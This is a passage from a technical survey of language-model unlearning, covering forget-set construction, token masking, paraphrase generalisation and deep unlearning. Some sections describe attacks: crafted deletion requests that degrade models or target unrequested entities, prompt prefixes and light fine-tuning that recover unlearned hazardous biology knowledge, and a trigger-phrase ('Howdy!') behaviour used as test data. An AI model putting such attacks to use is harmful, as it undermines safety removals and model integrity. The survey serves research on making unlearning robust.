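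3. Reconfession. GPT-4o looks for objects that may have details of their own, such as a book with a year of publication. The target model supplies the missing detail or replies that it doesn't know, which ends that line of questioning.
4. Questions. GPT-4o writes one question for each basic fact and two for each fact with an added detail.
5. Consistency check. The target model answers every question five more times. A separate classifier estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict the original one, and CONFS discards the pair if the average reaches 0.7.

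CONFS counts a claim as known if the model states it consistently, even if the claim is false. This is sensible for privacy, because a model that always gives the same wrong address for someone can still send strangers to that house. But the threshold is lenient. If three of the five new answers contradict the original and two agree, the average contradiction score is 0.6 and the pair stays in the forget set.

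The check mattered more than any other step. On 20 TOFU authors, it cut the set from 757 pairs to 300, and the share that matched a fact the researchers had taught the model rose from 23% to 43%. The set covered about 38% of the 400 taught facts both before and after the check. That figure is probably too low, because a taught answer may combine several facts, and the scoring counted no match when CONFS spread them over several questions.

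The next table compares four forget sets on TOFU, again by the probability of the right answer. "Single prompt" means that the developer asked a model for as many question-answer pairs about the person as possible. "RWKU-style" sets come from the RWKU benchmark's elicitation procedure. Before unlearning, the model gave the right answers a probability of about 0.99 for both groups of facts.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent: target authors | Gradient ascent: other authors | NPO: target authors | NPO: other authors |
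|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 pairs that the model was taught | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.353 |
| Single prompt | 0.540 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.454 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.634 | 0.580 |
| CONFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.443 | 0.681 |

CONFS did best of the three sets that a developer could build without the original data, and it was the only one of all four sets that clearly separated the target authors from the others. The taught pairs match the model's knowledge perfectly, yet unlearning with them damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors almost as much as its knowledge of the targets. Something besides the match must therefore matter, possibly the format. The taught pairs have the same style of long answer as the pairs about the other authors, while CONFS asks for short values such as a city or a date.

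Much of the CONFS set is also still wrong by the paper's own standard, since 54% of its facts lie outside what the researchers taught the model, compared with 68% for the RWKU-style set and 91% for the single prompt. Some of that 54% may be inventions that the model repeats consistently, which CONFS would count as known. The loss on other authors' facts was 0.45 before unlearning and rose by 0.11 with CONFS, 0.31 with the RWKU-style set and 3.53 with the single prompt. The theory predicts this order, but the three forget sets also differ in size and format, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from unknown facts.

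The advantage of CONFS nearly disappeared on real people. For ten famous people from RWKU, gradient ascent lowered the score on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with the RWKU-style set. With NPO, the score fell to 0.080 with both sets. The sets differed substantially only with refusal training, where the score was 0.368 with CONFS and 0.525 with the RWKU-style set. A model knows a lot about famous people, so perhaps it invents less about them, which leaves less for the consistency check to remove.

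CONFS doesn't have to send a private person's details to GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4o with open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters lowered a combined score for coverage and accuracy only from 0.40 to 0.38 and 0.37.

### Does forgetting really stop at the list?

Ma and colleagues also found that models forget less with elicited sets than with complete ones, and that better coverage improves forgetting. They attributed the drop in general usefulness from larger sets to the extra training steps. Larger sets may also reduce usefulness because they contain more facts the model doesn't know, since a model that has already produced 30 facts about an obscure author is more likely to make up the next ten.

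When Wu and colleagues made a model forget some facts about a person, its recall of the others weakened too, but it had learned all those facts together in one paragraph. A newspaper article resembles that paragraph more than TOFU's separate questions. So if Varga's list omits her doctor's name, the model may forget the name anyway, but it may also forget her job, which she wanted it to remember.

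*From Anchors to Supervision* uses the same standard as CONFS for what belongs in a forget set. Its method checks whether the model repeatedly produces an item, not whether the item is correct, and the paper reports results comparable to those from forget sets written with outside references.

### Texts with missing or altered words

A forget set can also be flawed because its texts are incomplete or reworded. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered WMDP's biology texts in three ways and then used them to unlearn with RMU on Zephyr-7B. They hid 30% of the tokens at random, had the model rewrite the texts, or had it rewrite them with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. They tested the model on the unaltered questions.

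| Forget texts | Biology accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original texts | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens hidden | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Rewritten with a watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |

The damage barely weakened forgetting unless more than about 30% of the tokens were missing or the watermark was strong enough to garble the text. Models trained on damaged texts also got over 93% of the same questions wrong as the model trained on the originals. Wang and colleagues conclude that the important words survive these changes and account for most of the forgetting.

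This is consistent with the TOFU experiment, because the two forget sets are incomplete in different ways. A paper on viruses with a third of its words hidden is still about viruses, and RMU disturbs the model's handling of the whole subject. Leaving the doctor's name off Varga's list, however, removes the only item that mentions it. A careless forget set can therefore work for a domain when it would fail for a list of personal facts. The drawback is that unlearning a domain can also disrupt harmless text on the subject. After unlearning, the models continued a passage about vaccine delivery with strings of symbols and line breaks.

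The same researchers used NPO to unlearn the Harry Potter books from MUSE, and the results support the claim of robustness less well. Scores on questions about the books fell from 59.4 to between 0 and 1.2 with every version of the forget texts. The retrained reference scores 28.9, so all the models had forgotten far too much, and the test can't rank forget sets when every score is near zero. MUSE also scores how well an attacker can tell that the model trained on the books, with zero as the ideal. That score was −57.5 before unlearning, −42.1 after unlearning with the original texts and −53.4 with the rewritten ones. Unlearning with rewritten texts therefore removed the answers but hardly reduced the evidence that the model had seen the books. This matters to someone who objects to a company using her record at all.

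### Requests meant to do harm

Anyone who can submit deletion requests can influence how a company changes its model. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) warned that even a user who can only query a model could alter the data in a deletion request so that honouring it makes the model much less useful. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, separates attacks meant to make the model worse in general from those meant to cause errors on particular inputs.

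Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested how image classifiers are damaged when a deletion request contains examples that were not in the training data. Unlearning crafted examples of this kind reduced accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet, a larger collection. Attackers who couldn't see the model's weights still reduced it to 8.5% and 1.3%. These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings. They also tried six ways of checking requests, and none stopped the harmful ones without also hampering legitimate ones.

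Even a perfect check that the data was in the training set wouldn't be enough to protect a model. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) reports that requests to delete unaltered training examples can severely damage a model, even when the requests cover no more than 1% of its training data.

The first-order formula explains why hostile and careless requests can have the same effect: in both cases, the gradient of the forget set overlaps with that of knowledge the company wants to keep. But the experiments with image classifiers don't show how large the danger is for language models. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites research on language models in which hostile forget sets either made the model worse overall, by linking common, harmless words to the unlearning, or made the forgetting reversible. If the company accepts only a name, it keeps out crafted texts but has to rely on the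 model's output about the person, including any fabrications.

A company can catch a general collapse by testing the model before release, and can undo it if it has kept the old weights. Narrow damage is harder to notice. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that targets an entity not included in any removal request. The attack needs no access to the training data or to the model's internals before deployment. Tests based on the requests would not cover that entity, so the company would need a broad set of questions about subjects that nobody had asked it to remove.

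## Which examples and which words in a forget set need unlearning?

When Wang and colleagues hid almost a third of the words in WMDP's biology texts, unlearning worked nearly as well as before, so part of that forget set seems to contribute very little. A developer who knew which part mattered could collect less data and perhaps damage the model less. Developers can choose both which texts to include and which words in each text the forget loss should penalise.

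### The coreset effect

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how much of a benchmark's forget set is needed for unlearning. A "coreset" is a small subset of a dataset that gives the same result as the whole. They used RMU or NPO to unlearn random samples of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets, and compared the results with unlearning the full sets. The table shows their WMDP results for Zephyr-7B. Each cell gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, where guessing gives 25%, and then, in brackets, accuracy on the general MMLU test.

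| Forget data | Biology, RMU | Biology, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7 (58.5) | 64.7 (58.5) | 44.5 (58.5) | 44.5 (58.5) |
| Full set | 30.5 (57.5) | 25.9 (52.2) | 26.4 (57.9) | 31.8 (56.8) |
| Random 10% | 27.6 (56.7) | 25.5 (50.7) | 26.0 (58.0) | 31.8 (56.9) |
| Random 5% | 28.0 (56.7) | 27.5 (54.1) | 26.7 (57.9) | 32.8 (57.2) |

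Unlearning on a random 5% of the texts was as effective as unlearning on all of them. With RMU, 1% was enough. On MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books, small samples also reduced verbatim copying about as much as the full sets did.

The smaller sets needed more passes. RMU normally makes one pass over the WMDP texts, but with 1% of them it needed more than 70 passes to forget as much. Seventy passes over 1% of the data process about 70% as much text as one pass over all of it, so the method reduces data collection but hardly reduces computation.

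Choosing the texts more carefully made little difference. Pal and colleagues ranked them by the size of their gradients, by their position among the model's internal representations, and by how strongly the model seems to have memorised them. With RMU and 5% of the biology texts, the three rankings gave accuracies of 27.4%, 26.2% and 30.5%. Random selection averaged 28.0% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

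Their explanation is that a few keywords drive the forgetting. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity from each coreset, deleted everything else, kept the keywords in their original order, and ran RMU on them for 300 passes. This produced most of the forgetting that the full coreset did. When asked to continue a passage about bacteria in urine samples, the resulting model wrote strings of stray words and punctuation, much as the other unlearned models did.

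### Efficient methods or easy benchmarks?

Pal and colleagues lean towards the second reading, and suspect that the forget sets are redundant because their texts are closely related. The evidence mostly supports them. WMDP's biology papers share a vocabulary, so almost any handful of them is enough for RMU to find which region of the model's activations to disturb. The standard RMU recipe had already used only the first 600 of about 25,000 available articles. A four-option test therefore can't show whether the model has lost each hazardous fact or has just stopped working on the subject.

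The MUSE result needs a different explanation, because copying is specific to a passage. If training against 5% of a book's passages stops a model from reciting the other 95%, the method has probably weakened recitation in general. In CleanSlate, UNDIAL similarly suppressed songs that nobody had asked to remove.

Redundancy is still useful to a developer who wants to remove a whole domain, because experts would need to gather far fewer dangerous papers. It doesn't help with a list of personal facts, because a model tends to keep whatever the list omits. Pal and colleagues didn't test TOFU because, they say, its p-value distinguishes methods poorly above 0.1. They expect the coreset effect would shrink a lot if the forget examples were independent.

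Unlearning on a small sample can also be less durable. When attackers searched for prompt prefixes that draw out forgotten knowledge, accuracy on the biology questions rose by about 21 points for the model unlearned on 5% of the texts and 22 points for the model unlearned on all of them, so the two were about equally easy to attack. But when Pal and colleagues trained NPO-unlearned models on up to 600 harmless examples, either school maths problems or news headlines, the hazardous knowledge came back in all of them. In some settings, most clearly when models unlearned on biology were then trained on maths, it came back faster and further in the models unlearned on small samples. Unlearning on a small sample therefore suits a model that a company keeps on its own servers better than one whose weights it publishes.

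### Choosing examples on purpose

Random selection works when every text in the forget set is relevant and the texts resemble one another. Two recent methods choose examples by rule. Both were tested against random selection, but "random" means something different in each test.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, ask which texts to delete from the training data before retraining, so as to remove an unwanted subject with as few deletions as possible. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of unwanted data, $p_2$ the distribution to preserve, and $p$ the distribution after editing. They require

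$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\Vert\,p)\geq\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\Vert\,p)\leq\varepsilon,$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ grows as $p$ gives less probability to data drawn from $q$. A large $\alpha$ means the edited data fits the unwanted subject badly, and a small $\varepsilon$ means it still fits the rest well.

Their rule, selective deletion, removes the unwanted examples that lie furthest from the average of the data to keep. Suppose ten examples to keep average 0, and three unwanted ones lie at 1, 2 and 9. The average of all thirteen is 0.92. Deleting the 9 lowers it to 0.25, while deleting both the 1 and the 2 lowers it only to 0.82. In simplified bounds for bell-shaped distributions, random deletion reaches removal level $\alpha$ after deleting a share $1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ of the unwanted data, and selective deletion does so after a share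 $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/4}$. At $\alpha=0.75$, these shares are 50% and 29%. The bounds omit constants and hold best when the two distributions are similar.

The experiments compared the rules by the share of unwanted data they had to delete to get halfway on the measure of forgetting.

| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Best selective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers, close to the kept data | 65% | 18% |
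| Synthetic numbers, far from the kept data | 65% | 50% |
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

On real text, the best rule favored examples that were both close to the average of the unwanted data and far from the average of the kept data. The paper's later version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, concludes that a domain's influence is often concentrated in a small subset of its samples. The 2025 experiments support this only weakly for text, since even the best rule required deleting three-quarters of the spam and 85% of the profane comments. The models were also small classifiers, retrained from scratch after each deletion. For a large language model, the rule could at most suggest which texts to give an unlearning method, and the experiments did not test that use.

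Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, start from an undesired output and choose both the forget set and the retain set from the training data. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of the loss on the undesired output $y$, and $g_x$ the gradient on a training text $x$. The score is their cosine similarity,

$$\rho(y,x)=\frac{\langle g_y,g_x\rangle}{\lVert g_y\rVert\,\lVert g_x\rVert}.$$

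Texts with the highest scores move the weights in the same direction as the undesired output and go into the forget set, while those with the lowest scores move them in the opposite direction and go into the retain set. The method, RASLIK, makes the search practical by using random projections to compress each gradient into a short list of numbers. Reversing the signs in the list for $y$ then finds the opposing texts without extra computation.

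They tested it on two mixtures of ordinary instructions and unwanted examples. In the first, a model learned to answer with science fiction whenever a prompt began with "Howdy!". In the second, it learned facts about a virtual world. The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B after unlearning with gradient ascent and a retain loss. Overlap is measured against the reference answers, and the last measure is a classifier's average probability that an answer is not science fiction.

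| Selection rule | "Howdy!": overlap on target | "Howdy!": overlap on other prompts | "Howdy!": not science fiction | Virtual world: overlap on target | Virtual world: overlap on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.569 | 0.844 | 0.040 | 0.174 | 0.264 |
| True labels | 0.239 | 0.418 | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.299 |
| RASLIK | 0.272 | 0.555 | 0.911 | 0.176 | 0.272 |

Random selection failed on the "Howdy!" data because it drew from the whole mixture, where fewer than one example in ten was unwanted. Pal and colleagues drew from a set that was entirely unwanted, so the two results don't conflict. RASLIK found the right material and preserved more of the model's other abilities than a forget set built from the true labels, but those abilities still fell well below their level with random selection. On the virtual world, RASLIK was no better than random selection for this model. With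 the smaller Pythia-2.8B and the same unlearning method, RASLIK cut overlap on the virtual-world target to 0.098, compared with 0.440 for random selection.

In another experiment relevant to the coreset effect, the researchers replaced half of a correctly labelled forget set with harmless examples, using Pythia and the "Howdy!" data. The scores barely changed, going from 0.084 to 0.079 on target prompts and from 0.147 to 0.149 on other prompts. Half the examples were apparently enough to remove the science fiction. But a score of about 0.15 on ordinary prompts means the model was badly damaged either way, which makes any difference between forget sets hard to detect.

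### The masked forget loss

Most words in a well-chosen text are still ordinary language, even in question-and-answer data. In TOFU, the answer to a question about an author's full name is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", and only the name itself is a secret.

A masked forget loss multiplies each token's term by a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for tokens that carry the target and 0 for the rest. For gradient ascent on a text of $T$ tokens,

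$$\ell_f^{\text{mask}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Setting $m_t=1$ for every token gives the ordinary document loss. Some methods also allow weights between 0 and 1. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), the reason for the split is that general words in a forget answer may also occur in the retain set, so penalising them works against the retain loss.

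The invented sentence "Ines Varga moved to 14 Mill Lane in spring." has ten tokens if each word, the number and the full stop count as one. In this example, the model has partly memorised the sentence and gives its tokens the probabilities below. Gradient ascent's push on a token with probability $p$ is again $1-p$.

| Token | Probability | Push without a mask | Push with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
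| Ines | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Varga | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| moved | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mill | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lane | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| spring | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Full stop | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total | | 4.89 | 0.85 |

Without a mask, the address receives 0.85 of a total push of 4.89, or about a sixth, and the rest goes to words that don't reveal where she lives. The unmasked loss falls by about 2.2 if the probability of "to" after "moved" drops from 0.9 to 0.1, which is slightly more than it falls if the probability of "14" drops from 0.4 to 0.05. A method can therefore lower the loss substantially by damaging the model's grammar.

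With the mask, only the address tokens contribute. The total push is smaller, so the developer may need more steps or a higher learning rate. If the loss averages over the selected tokens instead of summing, each address token counts for a third of the loss rather than a tenth. Changing "14" also slightly changes the model's predictions for the other words, despite the zeros in the last column, because all ten tokens share the same weights.

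### Who marks the tokens?

In the example, a person can see which words matter, but a forget set with a million tokens needs an automatic rule. Researchers have tried basing this rule on several signals.

*Selective Forgetting* (2024), an early attempt, marks spans of text in two ways. The first selects tokens to which the model gives a low probability during training, on the theory that private details are hard to predict. The second has a large language model read each text and list the sensitive spans. The first method takes almost no extra compute but can choose badly. If the probabilities in the table above come from the model that is about to unlearn, a cut-off of 0.2 selects "Ines", "moved" and "spring" but leaves out the whole address, because the model has already learned the address too well. The second method avoids this problem but requires showing the private text to another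 model. According to Wan and colleagues, the experiments covered only models of the GPT-Neo family, which were already old at the time.

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, compare two assistant models instead. One has usually trained on all the data and the other only on the retain set. A token is marked when their probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

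$$m_t=1\ \text{ if }\ \lvert p^{(1)}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-p^{(2)}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\rvert>\gamma.$$

This is the most direct of the signals, since it measures what the forget data taught. Both assistants give "to" a similar probability, but only the one trained on text about Ines Varga should give "14" a high one. The assistants can be fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B or simple n-gram models, which count short runs of words and take up about 20 megabytes. The method also penalises the two tokens on each side of a marked token, because early trials suggested that this helps to remove the whole phrase. In the example, marking the three address tokens would also add "moved", "to", "in" and "spring", so seven of the ten tokens would again be in the loss.

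The closest comparison is gradient ascent with the same retain loss but no mask. The table also shows NPO with a retain loss. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in the last three columns.

| Method | News: copying | News: answers on forget texts | TOFU: answers on forget authors | News: answers on retain texts | TOFU: other invented authors | TOFU: world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
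| Original model | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent, no mask | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| NPO, no mask | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent, mask from n-gram models | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent, mask from language models | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The gain in preserved knowledge over the unmasked version is small, though Wan and colleagues call it remarkable. With the mask, the score on the news retain texts rises from 0.17 to 0.20, compared with 0.55 before unlearning, and the score on world facts falls. NPO without a mask kept more of the news, though it also forgot less. After the news unlearning, the masked models scored 0.19 and 0.26 on MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25, so the mask did not preserve their general knowledge. Wan and colleagues aimed for a score of zero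 on the forget texts, well below the retrained reference's score, and a mask might show more benefit if training stopped earlier.

Outside a benchmark, it is also awkward to need an assistant that never saw the forget data. A large assistant would be close to the retrained reference that the developer was trying to avoid building. The n-gram version avoids this problem with little compute and did at least as well on the news data.

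More recent methods try to do without assistants. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the entropy of the model's own prediction,

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. Entropy is high when many continuations seem possible and low when one is nearly certain. They report that informative tokens tend to have higher entropy than structural ones, and that their weighting forgets more and preserves more than earlier token-level methods. In the example it would weight "14" heavily, since a house number could be anything, and "Lane" lightly. But it would probably also favour "spring", because a sentence could name many times of year there. The method may also struggle where a model has memorised a text perfectly, because its prediction at the secret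 is then nearly certain and the entropy low.

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) combines entropy with a measure of how predictions respond when parts of the text are masked. It applies token-level versions of four unlearning algorithms to Phi-1.5, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B on TOFU and WMDP, and reports improvements of up to 32.6% in forgetting and up to 19.0% in preserved ability. These are the best results among many combinations, so a developer should expect smaller gains.

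*Learning What to Forget* (2026) criticises most earlier rules for getting their token weights from outside the unlearning process, through annotations, extra models or heuristics. Its method learns the weights during unlearning and treats conflict with the retain set as evidence that a token is ordinary language. If penalising "to" hurts performance on the retain texts and penalising "14" doesn't, "to" should end up with the smaller weight. The quality of the weights therefore depends on the retain set, which can protect only what it contains.

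*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) again uses an outside tool, a named-entity recogniser, which is a small model that finds names in text. The method runs it over the forget set's questions and answers, cleans up the result, and adds any target names it missed. The marked tokens are then used to set rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own outputs. A mention of the target counts as forbidden knowledge in an ordinary answer but is acceptable in a refusal, such as one that tells the user the model has no information about the target. A recogniser suits names and places, but it could easily miss Ines Varga's illness, whose name is probably a common noun.

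| Work | What marks the tokens | What it needs besides the target model and forget set |
|---|---|---|
| *Selective Forgetting* | Low probability, or a language model's annotations | Nothing for the first rule, an annotating model for the second |
| Wan and colleagues | A difference between two assistants | Two assistants, usually including one trained without the forget data |
| Koh and colleagues | The model's own uncertainty | Nothing |
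| *Unlearning What Matters* | Attribution by masking, weighted by uncertainty | Nothing |
| *Learning What to Forget* | Weights learned during unlearning | A retain set that resembles ordinary use |
| *What Should LLMs Forget* | A named-entity recogniser | The recogniser and a clean-up step |

### Can a mask hide a fact in one wording only?

With a narrow mask, the model learns not to write "14 Mill Lane" after "Ines Varga moved to". It may still answer a user who asks for the house number of the nurse on Mill Lane, because that prompt is worded differently. The unmasked loss has the same weakness, but it also disturbs how the model handles her name and the rest of the sentence, which may help hide the address in other contexts. If so, masking preserves the model's abilities partly because the model forgets less.

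*Unlearning What Matters* acknowledges that because its method concentrates on few tokens, traces of the knowledge may survive, and adversarial questions or further training might recover them. It leaves that test to future work. In form-transfer experiments by Ye and colleagues, methods that mostly suppressed particular tokens left models able to pick the same answer from a list, which is another reason for concern.

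The keyword experiment by Pal and colleagues is evidence against the objection. Their model trained on isolated words and still lost most of its accuracy on full multiple-choice questions, so forgetting did carry over to a new format. But RMU disturbs the model's activations across a whole subject, whereas a masked gradient-ascent loss lowers the probability of particular tokens in a particular context. We therefore can't infer much from this result about using a masked loss to unlearn an address. In the news experiment by Wan and colleagues, training on masked articles also reduced scores on separate questions almost to zero. That would be strong evidence against the objection if the same models hadn't also fallen to about the level of guessing on MMLU.

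A fair test would unlearn the same facts with and without a mask, stop both runs at the same level of general ability, and compare them on new wordings of those facts. Until someone reports such a test, using a mask with several statements of each fact is safer than applying a mask to only one.

For partial requests like Ines Varga's, a mask also lets the developer penalise her address without penalising the mention of her job in the same paragraph. The model may still lose both facts if it learned them together, as happened in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

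## Does forgetting reach paraphrases, implied facts and other languages?

A forget set contains some wordings of some facts, while the target of unlearning is the facts themselves. If engineers train a model to forget "Ines Varga moved to 14 Mill Lane", it should also withhold this fact from someone who words the question differently, asks in Hungarian, or asks who lives at 14 Mill Lane. Forgetting generalises if it extends to such cases.

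### Small changes to the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, made small changes to benchmark questions. They did not use nonsense strings, translation or access to the weights, so a failure could not be attributed to a sophisticated attack.

A test on TOFU joined a question about an author to be forgotten to a question about an author to be kept. A retrained model invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. Given one such pair, a model trained to prefer refusals said it wasn't sure it could help, so it also withheld the answer it should have kept. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material, failed to flag the same pair, and the model named both authors.

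One WMDP experiment replaced a wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the forget texts. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better with this change. After unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy dropped by about 28 points, to near chance.

They also found that some methods had adapted to the test. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on a phrase that the testing software put before every question. Without that phrase, its accuracy was 37%, worse than chance. On TOFU, a filter that blocked any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name was almost perfect, missing only one exchange that gave just the surname.

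Most of these numbers measure damage to answers the model should have kept, so they are strong evidence that the benchmarks were too easy but weaker evidence that the model retains facts it was meant to forget.

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, used paired questions on four benchmarks. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the model's answers about other fiction had an overlap of 0.31 with the original model's answers, and 0.14 when a Harry Potter question came first. Some of this drop may have nothing to do with unlearning, because the original model may also answer differently when it gets two questions at once, and the main results include no such score for it. The test with replaced options has a proper comparison. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent, NPO and a method called SCRUB changed by less than two points.

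### Reworded and indirect questions

Newer benchmarks also test the forgotten fact in other forms. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built UGBench, which applies 13 methods to a 1.3-billion-weight Phi model and LLaMA2-7B. It includes reworded questions about TOFU and Harry Potter, and three kinds of indirect question about real facts:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
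| Used for unlearning | Who is the son of Prince Charles? |
| Same person, other name | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? |
| Reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? |
| One step further | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? |

The methods consistently generalised poorly, and unlearned models could still recall paraphrases of the forgotten answers. Reworded questions also brought back many of the unlearned scientific claims. The indirect examples aren't ideal tests, because Charles has two sons. Whether the model should lose the reversed fact also depends on the request.

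The UGBench paper proposes a remedy, PERMU, which adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name. The model then predicts words that fit the grammar but not the fact. PERMU uses the difference between the noisy and normal predictions to set a new training target, which lowers the probability of every likely answer, not only the listed one. The paper reports gains of up to 50.13% in forgetting and 43.53% in generalisation.

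Results also depend on the form of the answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that models with the same multiple-choice score could differ significantly on open-ended questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that results depended on whether the test compared the probabilities of the answer letters or of the answer texts.

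### Four questions for every fact

A larger audit can change how much forgetting a benchmark appears to show. Jiang and colleagues took their lists of facts in the MUSE corpora and removed those that also appeared in the retain set. They then gave a language model each remaining fact with its source passage and had it write roughly four questions per fact. The table counts answers that contained the whole reference answer. The unlearning method was gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set.

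| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, MUSE's 100 questions | 33 | 18 | 45% |
| News, 69,609 questions | 4,688 | 3,702 | 21% |
| Books, MUSE's 100 questions | 25 | 6 | 76% |
| Books, 111,855 questions | 4,729 | 3,490 | 26% |

On the larger sets, the same method removed a much smaller share of what the model could answer. But even before unlearning, the model answered only 4% to 7% of the new questions in full, and some of those answers may be easy to guess. The comparison doesn't include a retrained reference, which would show how many. The questions are also imperfect. In a manual check, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate, though the answers matched the source text more often.

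### When other facts imply the forgotten one

A model can lose every wording of a fact and still be able to work it out. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model still knows. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts it has lost, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of logical rules. If $\Omega$ stands for everything that follows from a set of facts by the rules, the model has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

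$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U,\,\mathcal{R}).$$

Suppose Ines Varga wants the model to forget that she is the aunt of a boy called Leo. The model also knows these facts about the family, with the confidence shown:

| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Leo's mother is Dora | 0.95 |
| Dora's sister is Ines | 0.90 |
| Leo's brother is Max | 0.70 |
| Max's mother is Dora | 0.80 |

If the model forgets only the target, that Ines is Leo's aunt, anyone can recover it by asking who Leo's mother is and who her sister is. Also removing "Leo's mother is Dora" doesn't help, because Leo's brother has the same mother and a user can ask about him instead. But if the model forgets that Dora and Ines are sisters, neither route leads to Ines.

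The target and the sisters fact form a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that leaving out either of them would let someone derive the target again. Two other such sets each contain the target, "Leo's mother is Dora" and one of the two facts about Max. Wu, Yadav and colleagues define a method's recall as the share of a minimal set that it removed, using the set for which this share is highest. A method that removes only the target and "Leo's mother is Dora" therefore has a recall of 2/3, although the target still follows from the remaining facts.

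Their dataset, the forerunner of Eval-DU+, has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules. They taught it to four models with up to 8 billion weights and removed 55 family facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a single fact with little other loss. But no method reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the facts outside the minimal set. The best result, gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, kept 77%. Fully removing a fact is harder than these results show, since a recall of 0.8 can still leave a way to deduce it.

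Deep unlearning is more demanding than retraining, because a model retrained without the sentence that calls Ines Leo's aunt could still derive the relationship.

### Cutting the routes: DUMIC

The invented families came with a full list of facts and rules. For facts a model learned in pretraining, someone first has to find out which other facts support the target. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, propose a method for this called DUMIC, which works in three steps:

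1. It asks the model for facts about the target's subject, such as Leo, and follows the people and things in the answers one link at a time towards the object, such as Ines. A tool called the Jacobian lens also translates the model's internal activations into words, which can add names that the answers left out.
2. Another language model judges whether the facts along each path really imply the target. DUMIC then keeps only facts that the target model answers correctly and confidently in a multiple-choice test.
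3. It chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path, and adds them to the forget set.

The third step solves a minimum cut problem. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the chosen set is

$$C^{*}=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

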